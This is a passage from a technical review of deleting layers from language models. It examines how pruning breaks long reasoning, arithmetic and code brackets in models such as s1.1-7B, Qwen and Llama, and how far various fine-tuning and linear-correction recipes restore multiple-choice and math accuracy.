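They infer that layer-deletion methods may need measurements on text from the intended domain. But the different ranking this gives may not be a better one. Shrestha and colleagues deleted layer 2 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the parent of s1.1-7B, and saw performance drop sharply and the text become much more repetitive. On MATH500, Block Influence, which is based on cosine similarity, ranks layer 2 of s1.1-7B as the safest to remove. Cosine similarity seems to be the wrong way to choose which layers to remove, whatever text it is measured on.

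### Loops and missing self-checks

To find out what goes wrong, Wang and colleagues read the outputs of s1.1-7B with one layer removed. In many of them, the model reached a promising intermediate result, then repeatedly questioned and rechecked it until it ran out of tokens.

One example from Wang and colleagues asks for how many integers k from −500 to 500 the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one real solution. The shortened model found k = 8 but kept returning to the negative values without settling them. All 500 negative values work, although Wang and colleagues describe them as invalid. With k = −1, for instance, the only solution is x = −1. The correct answer is therefore 501. The model was right to return to the negative values, but it could not finish that case.

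Self-BLEU measures repetition as the average textual similarity of each sentence to all the others, so a higher score means less variety. The scores below are for the AIME24 outputs.

| Model | Reverse order, 1 layer | Reverse order, 2 layers | LaCo, 1 layer | LaCo, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 0.521 | 0.442 | 0.812 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.586 | 0.674 |

Wang and colleagues report much higher repetition scores for ShortGPT and LaCo and present repetition as a main cause of the collapse. The reverse-order models do not fit that account. When s1.1-7B lost its second layer from the top, its output became less repetitive, yet extra thinking tokens no longer helped. The LaCo version with two layers removed had the most repetitive output of all, but was the one that matched or beat the intact model in parallel scaling.

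They also filtered out the unproductive loops in s1.1-7B's AIME24 answers, then used GPT-4o-mini to count three behaviours that tend to accompany good reasoning: checking a result, going back to try another approach, and splitting the problem into smaller goals. The numbers are consistent with averages per problem.

| Behaviour | Intact | ShortGPT 1 | ShortGPT 2 | Reverse 1 | Reverse 2 | LaCo 1 | LaCo 2 |
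|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 2.17 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Going back | 2.07 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Setting subgoals | 4.97 | 2.37 | 1.23 | 4.20 | 2.07 | 3.10 | 0.17 |

Checking fell by more than half in every version and disappeared when two layers were deleted in reverse order, so the paper understates the decline by calling it modest. Unlike repetition, the loss of checking appears under all three methods, so it tracks the loss of sequential scaling more closely. The filter is a possible weakness because it removes loops such as "let me check again", which are also checks, from the count.

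### Removing one layer at a time

Deleting several layers at once mixes their effects, so a few teams have deleted one layer at a time. Wang and colleagues did this for both reasoning models on AIME24 and found that most single deletions hurt sequential scaling, often substantially. They conclude that long reasoning depends on layers throughout the stack. Each of the 64 deletions was tested on 30 problems, so the ranking of individual layers must be quite noisy, but the overall decline is too widespread to be due to chance.

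Shrestha and colleagues tested ordinary instruction models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on GSM8K, the coding test HumanEval+ and the news summarization test XSUM. Several early layers in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama could be removed with minimal effect. Removing certain others caused sharp drops in math and coding, and the positions of those layers varied by model and task. Summaries stayed about as good as before unless the removal ruined the text altogether.

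The two studies used different tests, which probably explains much of the difference. A GSM8K solution takes perhaps a couple of hundred tokens, while the AIME24 runs allowed up to 8,192, so a slight weakness has far more chances to affect the answer.

Song and colleagues measured how removing layers from Llama 3.1 8B affected its scores on two multiple-choice tests. On HellaSwag, removing early layers lowered the score by up to 30 points, while removing later ones had almost no effect. On MathQA, a set of math word problems with listed answers, no single deletion lowered the score by more than about 6 points, but the losses continued into the middle of the stack. Math depended on more of the layers even when the model only had to choose an answer.

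The losses were much larger when the same team had models write out GSM8K solutions. In Qwen3-8B, several single deletions, including layers 6, 23 and 35, lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. Layer 35 is the final layer, which Gromov and colleagues already advise against removing. Song and colleagues also switched off its 32 attention heads one at a time. Most made little difference, but a few lowered accuracy by around 60 points each. Removing one attention head can therefore reduce math accuracy more than removing several whole layers reduces MMLU accuracy.

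Song and colleagues conclude from results like these that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, as Gromov and colleagues had guessed. That generalisation is shaky. In Song's own experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, deleting shallow and middle layers reduced GSM8K accuracy the most, by 60 points or more, and deleting deep layers reduced it less. Shrestha and colleagues also found that some deep layers in Llama could be removed. Whether math survives the deletion of late layers therefore depends on the model.

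Studies agree more closely that reasoning training largely does not change which layers matter. Shrestha and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Aadim Nepal and others, a group that partly overlaps with theirs. According to its title, pretraining determines which layers matter for math, and later training does not change this. Song and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from a DeepSeek reasoning model. Both depended on their shallow and middle layers, although losing deep layers affected the distilled version slightly less.

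### Arithmetic and brackets without long answers

A model can fail a word problem for many reasons. Shrestha and colleagues ruled out most of them by using 200 single-digit arithmetic problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and scoring only the model's most likely next digit, so it had no chance to loop or drift off topic.

In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting single layers near the middle of the stack caused large drops on this test, at roughly the same positions as the drops on GSM8K. In Qwen, the arithmetic mistakes came mostly from deleting deeper layers. One shortened model, for example, correctly set up a word problem about a farmer with 32 chickens that lay 6 eggs a day, but then wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 (it is 192) and that 364 × 7 is 2,448 (it is 2,548).

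They then removed seven of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 28 layers, chosen by Block Influence, and ran the test again, along with a second one for code. The code test has 200 short Python expressions, each missing its last closing bracket, and the model must supply the right kind of bracket.

| Test | Intact | Seven layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, next digit only | 96% | 37% |
| Sums, written answer | 80% | 22% |
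| Missing bracket | 85% | 40% |

Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10% on the digit test, so the shortened model kept roughly 31% of the original model's lead over guessing. On the bracket test, random guessing among the three kinds of closing bracket would get a third right, so the shortened model kept only about 13% of the lead, less than its raw score suggests. Across three model families, removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy on the digit test from 72.5% to 29%.

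The bracket failures also appear in real programs. Deleting layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced brackets, such as one that opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one. Such a program does not run, even if its logic is sensible.

Choosing which layers to remove based on math performance did not preserve Qwen's math ability. In a separate experiment, Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from the same model with a greedy search, which repeatedly deletes the layer whose removal hurts performance on GSM8K training problems least. The pruned model solved 2.1% of the GSM8K test, compared with 89.4% for the intact model. Llama 3.1 8B, with eight layers deleted by cosine similarity, fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Both models recover part of the lost accuracy with training.

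The greedy result is surprising, since the search tested on the right kind of problem at every step. Seven layers may be too many to remove from this model, whichever ones are chosen. A greedy search can also fail because the layer whose removal does the least damage on its own may become important once other layers are removed.

### Lost arithmetic, accumulated slips or broken text

Researchers have offered three explanations for the fall in math scores. Lost arithmetic has the most direct evidence, because the digit test has no long output that could account for the errors. It also fits the order experiments, where Sun and colleagues traced one GSM8K failure to arithmetic. But the digit test requires the model to do both operations in one pass without writing down the intermediate result, whereas in a GSM8K solution it would write 7 + 5 = 12 first. The 37% score on the digit test therefore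 doesn't show how often the model gets one written step right. Lost arithmetic also can't explain the bracket errors, so the damage extends beyond number skills.

Slips that accumulate over a long output would explain why AIME24 collapses so much earlier than MMLU. Take an invented model that makes a fatal slip once every 20,000 tokens on average, and suppose deleting a layer makes such slips five times as common. The chance of finishing without one is then:

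| Length of answer | Intact | One layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 99% | 95% |
| 8,192 tokens | 66% | 13% |

The same damage barely affects short answers but ruins long ones. Real reasoning models gain from longer reasoning because they catch and correct some of their slips, whereas in this simple picture extra length only hurts. If deleting layers makes slips more common and also makes the model check its work less, as the counts for s1.1-7B suggest, accuracy stays flat or falls as tokens are added, as Wang and colleagues saw.

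The arithmetic results show that slips during writing are not the whole problem. If they were, the shortened Qwen would have stayed near 96% on the digit test. Writing does add to the damage, though. Having to write the answer lowered the intact model's score by 16 points and the shortened model's by 15, which is a sixth of the intact model's score but two-fifths of the shortened model's.

Broken text is the easiest of the three failures to see but the weakest as a general cause. Shrestha and colleagues found that Qwen's and Llama's text was mostly still intact where their math and coding scores dropped sharply. Mistral became very repetitive without layer 24, but its scores did not fall to match because it answered correctly and then kept rambling. Repetition does coincide with score drops in some places, such as layer 2 in Qwen, and a model stuck in a loop can't finish a proof. It is unclear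 how often the loop causes the failure and how often the model loops because it has no next step.

One AIME24 attempt by s1.1-7B with a single layer removed contains all three failures. The problem asks for the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n, and then for the smallest m such that p² divides m⁴ + 1. The correct answer is m = 110. The model correctly found p = 17 and began trying values of m. At m = 6 it gave the remainder of 1,297 on division by 17 as 1, when it is 5. At m = 8 it correctly wrote 4,097 as 17 × 241, but also as 17 × 17 × 14, which is 4,046. Neither error made it miss the answer, since neither 6 nor 8 is a solution. It then skipped to m = 17, worked out that 17 divides 83,521 − 17, which is true but doesn't help, and repeated that line until its output ended.

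## Brief fine-tuning and the recovery of multiple-choice accuracy

Brief fine-tuning can recover most of the multiple-choice accuracy that a model loses when layers are removed, sometimes even when its score has fallen to the level of guessing. The amount recovered varies widely between recipes, which differ in the weights they train, the text they use and the length of the run. In *SHIFT-LLM*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a correction by solving a set of linear equations instead of training.

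| Recipe | What it changes | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Paired layers only | all weights in the paired layers | pretraining text, about 8,000 steps |
| QLoRA on web text | small added matrices | 164 or 328 million tokens |
| LoRA on instructions | small added matrices | a public instruction set, two passes |
| Output end only | the output matrix and the last three layers | the same instruction set |
| QLoRA on self-generated answers | small added matrices | 50,000 prompts twice or 90,000 once |
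| Linear correction | one small map in place of each deleted layer | a few hundred samples, no training |

Where a study gives the score before and after the repair, the two can be compared with the intact model's score:

share of loss restored = (after − before) / (intact − before)

This figure needs no correction for guessing, because the chance score cancels out of both differences.

### Training only the paired layers

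González and colleagues grouped 12 consecutive layers of Llama 3.2 3B, starting at layer 13, into six pairs, which cut the effective depth from 28 to 22. They then trained only those layers on RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. MMLU accuracy rose for about 8,000 steps and then levelled off.

| Version | MMLU | Raw retention | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 56.1% | | |
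| Paired, no training | 46.9% | 84% | 71% |
| Paired, 8,192 steps | 53.0% | 94% | 90% |

Fine-tuning restored 6.0 of the 9.2 points lost on this test, or about two-thirds. The fine-tuned model, with six pairs of layers removed, still scores about two points below the model with five pairs removed and no fine-tuning, which reached 54.8% at a depth of 23.

A later version of the paper describes a similar experiment on Qwen3 4B, in which 18 of the 36 layers were paired, giving an effective depth of 27. The team trained the paired layers with 32 text samples per step. ARC-Challenge, the harder of the two ARC sets, recovered more slowly than MMLU.

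| Steps | MMLU | Loss restored | ARC-Challenge | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.1% | | 44.5% | |
| 1,024 | 60.6% | 63% | 49.3% | 33% |
| 4,096 | 62.0% | 69% | 51.0% | 45% |
| 8,192 | 61.3% | 66% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Intact | 70.1% | | 58.9% | |

Nearly all the MMLU gain came in the first 1,024 steps, or about 33,000 samples. Training for eight times as long added less than a percentage point. Without fine-tuning, the same model scores 63.6% with seven pairs removed and 54.0% with eight. Fine-tuning the model with nine pairs removed brought its score between these two.

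González and colleagues think that more training or a smarter strategy might help, but they also suspect a trade-off that optimisation can't remove. The construction of a pair gives some reason to agree with the second view, because the second layer has to learn to estimate the first layer's effect from their shared input, using weights that already serve other functions.

### Healing with web text

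Gromov and colleagues treat QLoRA fine-tuning, which they call healing, as optional when they remove blocks of layers chosen by similarity, where it had a modest effect on MMLU, but as necessary when they use the simpler rule of removing the deepest layers except the last.

The simpler rule needs brief fine-tuning more than similarity selection does. Suppose an 80-layer model loses 32 layers. Similarity selection removes the stretch whose input and output are most alike, so the next layer receives something close to what it saw in pretraining. The simpler rule deletes layers 48 to 79 and connects layer 47 directly to layer 80, however much layer 47's output differs from the input layer 80 saw in pretraining. Layer 80 has to handle that whole mismatch, and the similarity measurements showed that the last layer does a different job from the rest.

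Gromov and colleagues take the flat part of the MMLU curve to mean that the remaining layers still hold the knowledge needed for a top score, and the later fall to chance to mean that this knowledge has been lost. On that account, healing repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the cut but doesn't restore lost knowledge, which would explain why it postponed the collapse only slightly.

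This explanation is plausible where accuracy stays flat but weaker where it collapses, because a model could still hold the knowledge and fail to choose the right letter, a skill that web text gives it little practice in. Gromov and colleagues also advise anyone fine-tuning a model for a particular task to combine healing with that training and to measure layer similarity on the same data.

### A correction fitted without training

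If the damage is largely a mismatch at the joint, a repair that involves no training should recover some of the lost accuracy. Bahri and colleagues built one at Huawei. A deleted layer would have added f(x) to its input x. They replace it with a much simpler map that approximates the missing contribution:

corrected output = x + xA + b

Here A is a square matrix and b a fixed vector. The procedure has three steps:

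1. Run the intact model once on a few hundred text samples. At each layer marked for deletion, record the vector that enters for each token and the vector the layer adds.
2. Choose the A and b that minimise the sum of |xA + b − f(x)|² over all recorded tokens, plus a small penalty on large values. This is ridge regression, and it has an exact solution.
3. Delete the layer and put the map in its place.

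As an example with single numbers, suppose a layer adds 0.5 when its input is 1, 0.8 when it is 2, and 1.1 when it is 3. If the penalty is negligible, the fit gives A = 0.3 and b = 0.2. For an input of 4, the map adds 1.4. If the real layer would have added 1.6, deletion alone leaves an error of 1.6, and the correction reduces it to 0.2.

In Llama 3.1 8B, where each vector has 4,096 entries, A holds about 16.8 million numbers, compared with roughly 218 million weights in a full layer. When the deleted layers are consecutive, their maps combine exactly into one, because applying two such maps in a row gives another map of the same form:

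(xM₁ + b₁)M₂ + b₂ = x(M₁M₂) + (b₁M₂ + b₂), where M = I + A

Eight consecutive deleted layers therefore need only one matrix, which has about 1% as many weights as the layers it replaces. When the deleted layers are scattered through the stack, Bahri and colleagues can shrink each matrix A by keeping only its largest components.

The map processes each token separately, so it cannot bring in information from earlier in the text as a deleted attention part did. Each map is also fitted to vectors from the intact model, but in the shortened model later maps receive the output of earlier approximations, so errors can build up.

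Bahri and colleagues tested the method on four models with a quarter of their layers removed. The scores below are averages over seven multiple-choice tests, with no solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The intact Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 71.0%, and the intact Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, averaged 66.8%.

| Rule for choosing layers | Llama, deleted | Llama, corrected | Loss restored | Vicuna, deleted | Vicuna, corrected |
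|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61.2 | 62.2 | 11% | 55.3 | 50.9 |
| Block Influence | 57.2 | 61.6 | 32% | 55.1 | 55.5 |
| Deepest layers | 43.3 | 59.1 | 57% | 53.5 | 53.0 |
| Taylor | 43.3 | 59.0 | 57% | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Smallest weights | 37.8 | 39.4 | 5% | 34.9 | 35.1 |

The correction, a fixed linear map, restored more than half the accuracy lost by removing Llama's deepest layers. This is good evidence for the joint account, since such a map can hardly contain exam knowledge. A large part of the damage must have been a regular shift in the vectors, which the map could undo.

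The gains are less impressive across all 24 combinations of model and rule. The correction raised the average in 22 of them, but the median gain was only about 1.7 points. Both failures were on Vicuna, where correcting the perplexity-based cut lowered the average by 4.4 points. On Llama, the two cuts that gained most had done badly before correction, and even afterward neither matched the uncorrected perplexity-based cut. Someone who can choose which layers to delete would therefore gain more from choosing well than from correcting a bad choice.

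The map can also serve as a starting point for training. Bahri and colleagues fine-tuned shortened models with LoRA on web text, with and without a trainable map in each gap. Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73.4% to 63.2% after deletion and LoRA alone, and to 65.5% with the map. They report that adding the map helped in most of the settings they tried.

### Training the output end of the model

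The clearest evidence that recovery depends on which weights are fine-tuned comes from Lu and colleagues' comparison. A Llama model with layers removed by a Taylor criterion scored 28.6% on MMLU after LoRA fine-tuning, but 62.8% when they instead trained all the weights in the output matrix and the last three layers. The second score's margin over random guessing is 88% of the intact model's.

The output matrix and the last three layers, which were trained in full, have about 1.2 billion weights, nearly a fifth of the 24-layer model. The output matrix alone has some 525 million, because it converts the final vector into a score for each of about 128,000 possible tokens. LoRA trains only a small fraction as many weights. Training these parts in full still takes little compute, because gradients travel back through only three layers, whereas LoRA matrices spread over the whole stack need gradients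 to go through all 24.

Which weights are trained may matter as well as how many. Removing some layers seems to break the model's ability to turn what it knows into an answer letter, a step that happens in the last layers. LoRA also adjusts those layers, but it can change them only in limited ways. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of training more weights from the effect of training these particular ones.

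### Training on the intact model's own answers

Shrestha and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data instead. In their method, self-generated responses (SGR), the shortened model trains on the intact model's answers to public prompts. They keep wrong answers as well as right ones because the aim is to imitate the original model as it is. Earlier work used the original model to rewrite a dataset's existing answers, whereas SGR discards those answers.

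The prompts came from Alpaca or Dolci, a newer set. At eight examples per step, each run takes 11,000 to 13,000 steps.

Self-generated answers probably help because the shortened model has to change less to produce them. For example, the dataset might answer a question about Australia's capital with a friendly paragraph, where the intact model would have written one short sentence. Training on the paragraph teaches the shortened model a new style while it is also adapting to the missing layers, whereas its remaining weights can nearly produce the short sentence already.

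The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent after Shrestha and colleagues used Block Influence to remove a quarter of each model's layers and fine-tuned the rest. The intact scores for Qwen and Mistral are calculated from the published scores and retention figures.

| Model | Intact | Alpaca, public answers | Alpaca, own answers | Dolci, public answers | Dolci, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
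| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9 | 24.2 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.6 | 50.7 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 55.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 56.9 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 40.4 |

Llama's raw MMLU retention is 0.36 after fine-tuning on public Alpaca, 0.94 after public Dolci and 0.98 after self-generated Dolci. Corrected for guessing, these become −2%, 91% and 97%. The model appears to have lost all its accuracy after the Alpaca run, but after a Dolci run of similar length it has lost almost none on this test.

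However, the change in training answers probably explains only a small part of Llama's 41-point jump from 24.2%. Shrestha and colleagues took the public-Alpaca figures for Llama and Gemma from Lu and colleagues, who trained with LoRA rather than QLoRA. The two teams may also have deleted different layers, because Lu and colleagues measured Block Influence on a handful of short book excerpts, while Shrestha and colleagues give web text as an example of what to measure it on. For the versions of Mistral and Qwen that Lu and colleagues did not test, replacing Alpaca's answers with the intact model's own raised MMLU by only 6.2 and 4.4 points.

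Averaged over seven multiple-choice tests, Llama's retention after the Block Influence cut was 25.9 points higher with SGR than with public Alpaca, and this is the gain that Shrestha and colleagues highlight. For the other combinations of model, cut and dataset, the gain ranged from roughly zero to 7.5 points and was mostly under four. SGR is consistently a little better than public answers, but the 25.9-point gain depends on an unusually poor baseline.

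Differences of a point or two between recipes deserve little weight. For the Llama cut trained on public Dolci, the paper reports an MMLU retention of 0.925 in one table and 0.943 in another, with average retention of 0.831 and 0.878. Shrestha and colleagues also conclude from one of these tables that QLoRA matches LoRA, but they compare QLoRA on Dolci with LoRA on Alpaca, so both the method and the data differ.

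Despite these objections, the shortened Llama did reach 66.8% after one pass over general instructions, which is further evidence that its 24 remaining layers still held the exam knowledge. A high score after any brief fine-tuning recipe is strong evidence that the knowledge remained, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it was lost, since another recipe might have brought the ability back.

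Gromov and colleagues identified their collapse points from low scores after a single recipe, so the same caution applies. Shrestha and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments removed a quarter of the layers, well short of the 45–55% at which Llama-2's accuracy collapsed, so they cannot show whether the Llama-2 models had lost the knowledge.

### Uneven recovery across tests

MMLU accuracy recovers unusually well in Llama. The next table shows accuracy after the same Block Influence cut and fine-tuning on Alpaca, with either the public answers or the model's own answers. The last column corrects the better of the two results for guessing. The table omits OpenBookQA, on which the intact model barely beats chance.

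| Test | Guessing | Intact | Public answers | Own answers | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 67.9 | 24.2 | 65.7 | 95% |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 77.6 | 115% |
| ARC-Easy | about 25 | 81.8 | 61.0 | 77.7 | 93% |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25 | 51.8 | 28.4 | 47.2 | 83% |
| PIQA | 50 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 77% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 59.1 | 42.0 | 49.5 | 72% |

Scores stayed furthest behind on PIQA and HellaSwag, where the model compares whole sentences or endings. Such scores follow next-token loss, as the earlier sweeps suggested for HellaSwag, so relearning how to answer by letter cannot restore them. Correcting the seven averages for guessing lowers Shrestha and colleagues' average retention for this model from 91.4% to about 86%.

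Brief fine-tuning did not restore Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy after layers were removed by Block Influence, and the score stayed between 35.6% and 40.4% with all four datasets. Deleting the deepest layers instead and training on self-generated Alpaca gave 62.8%. On the other tests, however, the Block Influence version scored higher. The figures below are for both cuts after training on self-generated Dolci, with the intact model's scores again calculated from retention.

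| Test | Intact | Block Influence | Kept | Deepest layers | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.1 | 40.4 | 31% | 54.2 | 59% |
| ARC-Easy | 87.8 | 76.1 | 81% | 57.2 | 51% |
| PIQA | 79.1 | 77.7 | 95% | 62.3 | 42% |
| HellaSwag | 54.9 | 46.7 | 73% | 37.2 | 41% |

Both models have 21 layers and received the same training. One keeps 95% of the original lead on PIQA and 31% on MMLU, while the other keeps 42% on PIQA and 59% on MMLU. Lu and colleagues' Llama cuts showed a similar split, so the pattern is not limited to one model or team.

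If the Qwen model had only lost the habit of answering with a letter, fine-tuning on 90,000 instruction examples might have been expected to restore more of its accuracy. The examples may contain too few multiple-choice questions, or the deleted layers may have held something that the exam subjects need and everyday tests don't. Training the output matrix and the last three layers, which restored accuracy in the Llama model pruned by the Taylor criterion, would be an obvious way to find out.

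A third Qwen cut, which Shrestha and colleagues made by greedy search, performs more evenly across the benchmarks. After fine-tuning on Dolci with self-generated answers, it scored 51.8% on MMLU, 76.3% on ARC-Easy and 73.9% on PIQA, which makes it the safer choice for someone who doesn't yet know which kind of question the model will be used for. Fine-tuning with public answers gave nearly the same MMLU score (51.9%), so generating answers didn't improve this cut's accuracy on that test.

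## Brief fine-tuning and the recovery of math accuracy

Brief fine-tuning also restores much of a shortened model's math accuracy, though usually a smaller share than it restores of multiple-choice accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B solved 0.9% of GSM8K problems after losing eight of its 32 layers. One QLoRA pass over the intact model's answers to about 90,000 general prompts raised that to 60.1%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. The same run restored nearly all of the shortened model's lost MMLU accuracy.

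### Recovery by number of layers removed

Shrestha and colleagues applied this recipe, self-generated responses (SGR), to Llama and Qwen2.5-7B at four depths each. They chose which layers to remove by Block Influence, greedy search or taking them from the top of the stack. The table shows how much GSM8K accuracy the models retained after fine-tuning.

| Model | Layers removed | Block Influence | Greedy search | Deepest layers |
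|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 32 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| | 3 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| | 6 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| | 8 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 of 28 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | 3 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| | 5 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| | 7 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

The Block Influence results for Qwen with two and three layers removed are identical to three decimals on all four generative tests in the paper, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The fall between three and five layers is too large to be the result of such an error.

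Llama loses math accuracy gradually as layers are removed, and the rule for choosing which layers to remove matters little until eight are gone. The rule matters a great deal in Qwen. With five layers removed and the same fine-tuning, Qwen keeps 82% of its original score under the greedy rule and 42% when the deepest layers are removed.

Math recovered less than MMLU in Llama but about as much in Qwen. Llama with eight layers removed by Block Influence kept 97% of its chance-corrected MMLU score and 76% of its GSM8K score. Qwen with seven layers removed by the same rule kept 31% on MMLU and 33% on GSM8K, and the greedy cut kept about 55% and 59%. Qwen's math did recover less than its everyday multiple-choice tests, such as PIQA, on which the Block Influence cut kept 95%.

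Training on the intact model's answers helps math more than multiple choice. With a quarter of the layers removed by Block Influence, replacing Dolci's public answers with the intact model's raised GSM8K retention from 0.47 to 0.76 in Llama, from 0.24 to 0.40 in Mistral, from 0.15 to 0.26 in Gemma2-2B and from 0.27 to 0.33 in Qwen. Shrestha and colleagues highlight a gain of 31.2 points for Llama, averaged over four generative tests. More than half of that average comes from news summaries, where retention rose from 0.07 to 0.75. That rise probably reflects style as much as quality.

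### Training on the math problems themselves

General instructions may contain too little arithmetic. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues had each intact model write eight solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems. They then trained all the weights of the shortened model on about 54,000 of these solutions, in two passes on three GPUs. The last column gives the accuracy of the general recipe, QLoRA on self-generated Dolci, for comparison.

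| Model | Layers removed | Intact | Before training | Peak, GSM8K solutions | General recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7, greedy | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8, cosine similarity | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 60.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 8, cosine similarity | 46.1% | | 11.3% | about 18% |

None of the three models came close to its original score, even though reporting each run's peak on the test set slightly overstates recovery. Shrestha and colleagues treat this as a favourable setting and conclude that neither generic data nor QLoRA explains the shortfall. That is reasonable for Qwen, but Llama's run in this setting ended almost nine points below its general run, which used fewer resources, so 51.5% can't be the limit of what Llama could recover. The Mistral comparison suggests the same, but less firmly, because the general run seems to have removed seven layers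 instead of eight.

One plausible reason is that Dolci is more varied. The GSM8K run trained on 7,473 questions eight times each, whereas Dolci has some 90,000 prompts on many subjects. A model whose layers must adjust to new neighbouring layers may need that wider range.

Another objection is that some of the training solutions were wrong. SGR keeps wrong answers, and the intact Mistral got only 42.6% of the training problems right, compared with 86.0% for Llama and 94.3% for Qwen. More than half of Mistral's training solutions were therefore wrong. This may well have slowed its recovery, but a perfect copy of the intact Mistral would still have scored 46.1%, so the wrong solutions don't limit accuracy to anywhere near 11.3%. They also can't explain the results of the other two models, whose training data was mostly correct.

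### Ten times the data

The most obvious objection to any claim that math can't be recovered is that the training budget in these experiments is small. Shrestha and colleagues tested this objection on the Qwen model with seven layers removed by Block Influence. They trained all its weights on the same answers as before, and separately ran QLoRA on a million self-generated answers, about ten times the original data. The table shows retention on GSM8K, two coding tests (HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the model writes a program from a written description) and XSUM summaries.

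| Training | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA, about 90,000 answers | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| All weights, same answers | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| QLoRA, 1 million answers | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

They read the flat mean as evidence that the gap is not caused by QLoRA or too little data. But the individual tasks moved in opposite directions. With ten times the data, GSM8K accuracy rose from 29.4% to 47.9%, while results on MBPP+ and summarization got worse. The amount of data therefore matters for math in this experiment, and there is no sign that the gain had run out. Training all the weights also beat QLoRA by 12 points on GSM8K. An earlier comparison in the same paper found the two methods about equal, but it used the greedy cut.

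Even so, a better choice of layers helped more than the extra data. The greedy cut reached a retention of 0.59 on GSM8K with the original 90,000 answers, while the Block Influence cut reached 0.54 with a million answers.

Shrestha and colleagues state that their results do not show that recovery is impossible. A million answers is far less training data than the tens of billions of tokens developers have used to retrain shortened models.

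### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the attempts that succeeded more likely. After the SGR stage, Shrestha and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K, with seven layers removed by Block Influence. Qwen's retention rose from 0.33 to 0.42, a smaller gain than it got from the million answers. Mistral's rose from 0.40 to about 0.61, at which point it solved 28.5% of the problems.

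Mistral's larger gain may come from the reward. RLVR reinforces only solutions that reach the right answer, so Mistral no longer had to imitate the intact model's many wrong ones. Mistral's accuracy stayed near its peak for 1,500 training steps and then declined sharply, so anyone using this method would need to know when to stop.

### What stays broken

Shrestha and colleagues reran their arithmetic and bracket tests on the same Qwen model after fine-tuning it. The last column is the share of the lost accuracy that fine-tuning recovered.

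| Test | Intact | Shortened | Fine-tuned | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, next digit only | 96% | 37% | 74% | 63% |
| Sums, written answer | 80% | 22% | 59% | 64% |
| Missing bracket | 85% | 40% | 49.5% | 21% |

The fine-tuned model still scores 15 points lower when it has to write out the answer, the same gap as before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore restored some of the model's arithmetic but did not make writing the answer easier. Accuracy on brackets barely recovered, and the fine-tuned models still wrote programs with unbalanced brackets and undefined variables.

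Across three model families, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the digit test from 29% to 51.1%, compared with 72.5% for the intact models. Llama came closest to its original accuracy, reaching about 50% compared with 60%. The intact Llama gets only 60% of these sums right in one pass, yet it solves 79% of GSM8K, because in a written solution it can do one operation at a time. Shrestha and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the remaining gaps a lower bound on the error that pruning introduces into harder problems.

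The team randomly sampled 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the shortened, fine-tuned one, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, sort them by cause. Logic errors made up 67 of the first hundred and 66 of the second, while pure arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23. The paper concludes that calculation causes a larger share of the shortened model's failures, but with samples this small, the increase could be chance.

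More importantly, these are shares of errors, and the shortened model makes far more of them. It fails on 70.6% of problems, compared with 10.6% for the intact model. Multiplying each share by the failure rate gives the number of errors per 100 problems:

| Cause | Intact | Shortened and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 7.1 | 46.6 |
| Arithmetic only | 1.5 | 16.2 |
| Both | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Right answer, badly formatted | 1.9 | 4.2 |

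Of the 60 additional failures per 100 problems, about 40 are logic errors and about 18 involve a miscalculation. Arithmetic errors grew roughly elevenfold and logic errors sevenfold, but most of the lost accuracy comes from setting up the problem incorrectly. More arithmetic practice alone would probably not close the gap.

### Long reasoning after fine-tuning

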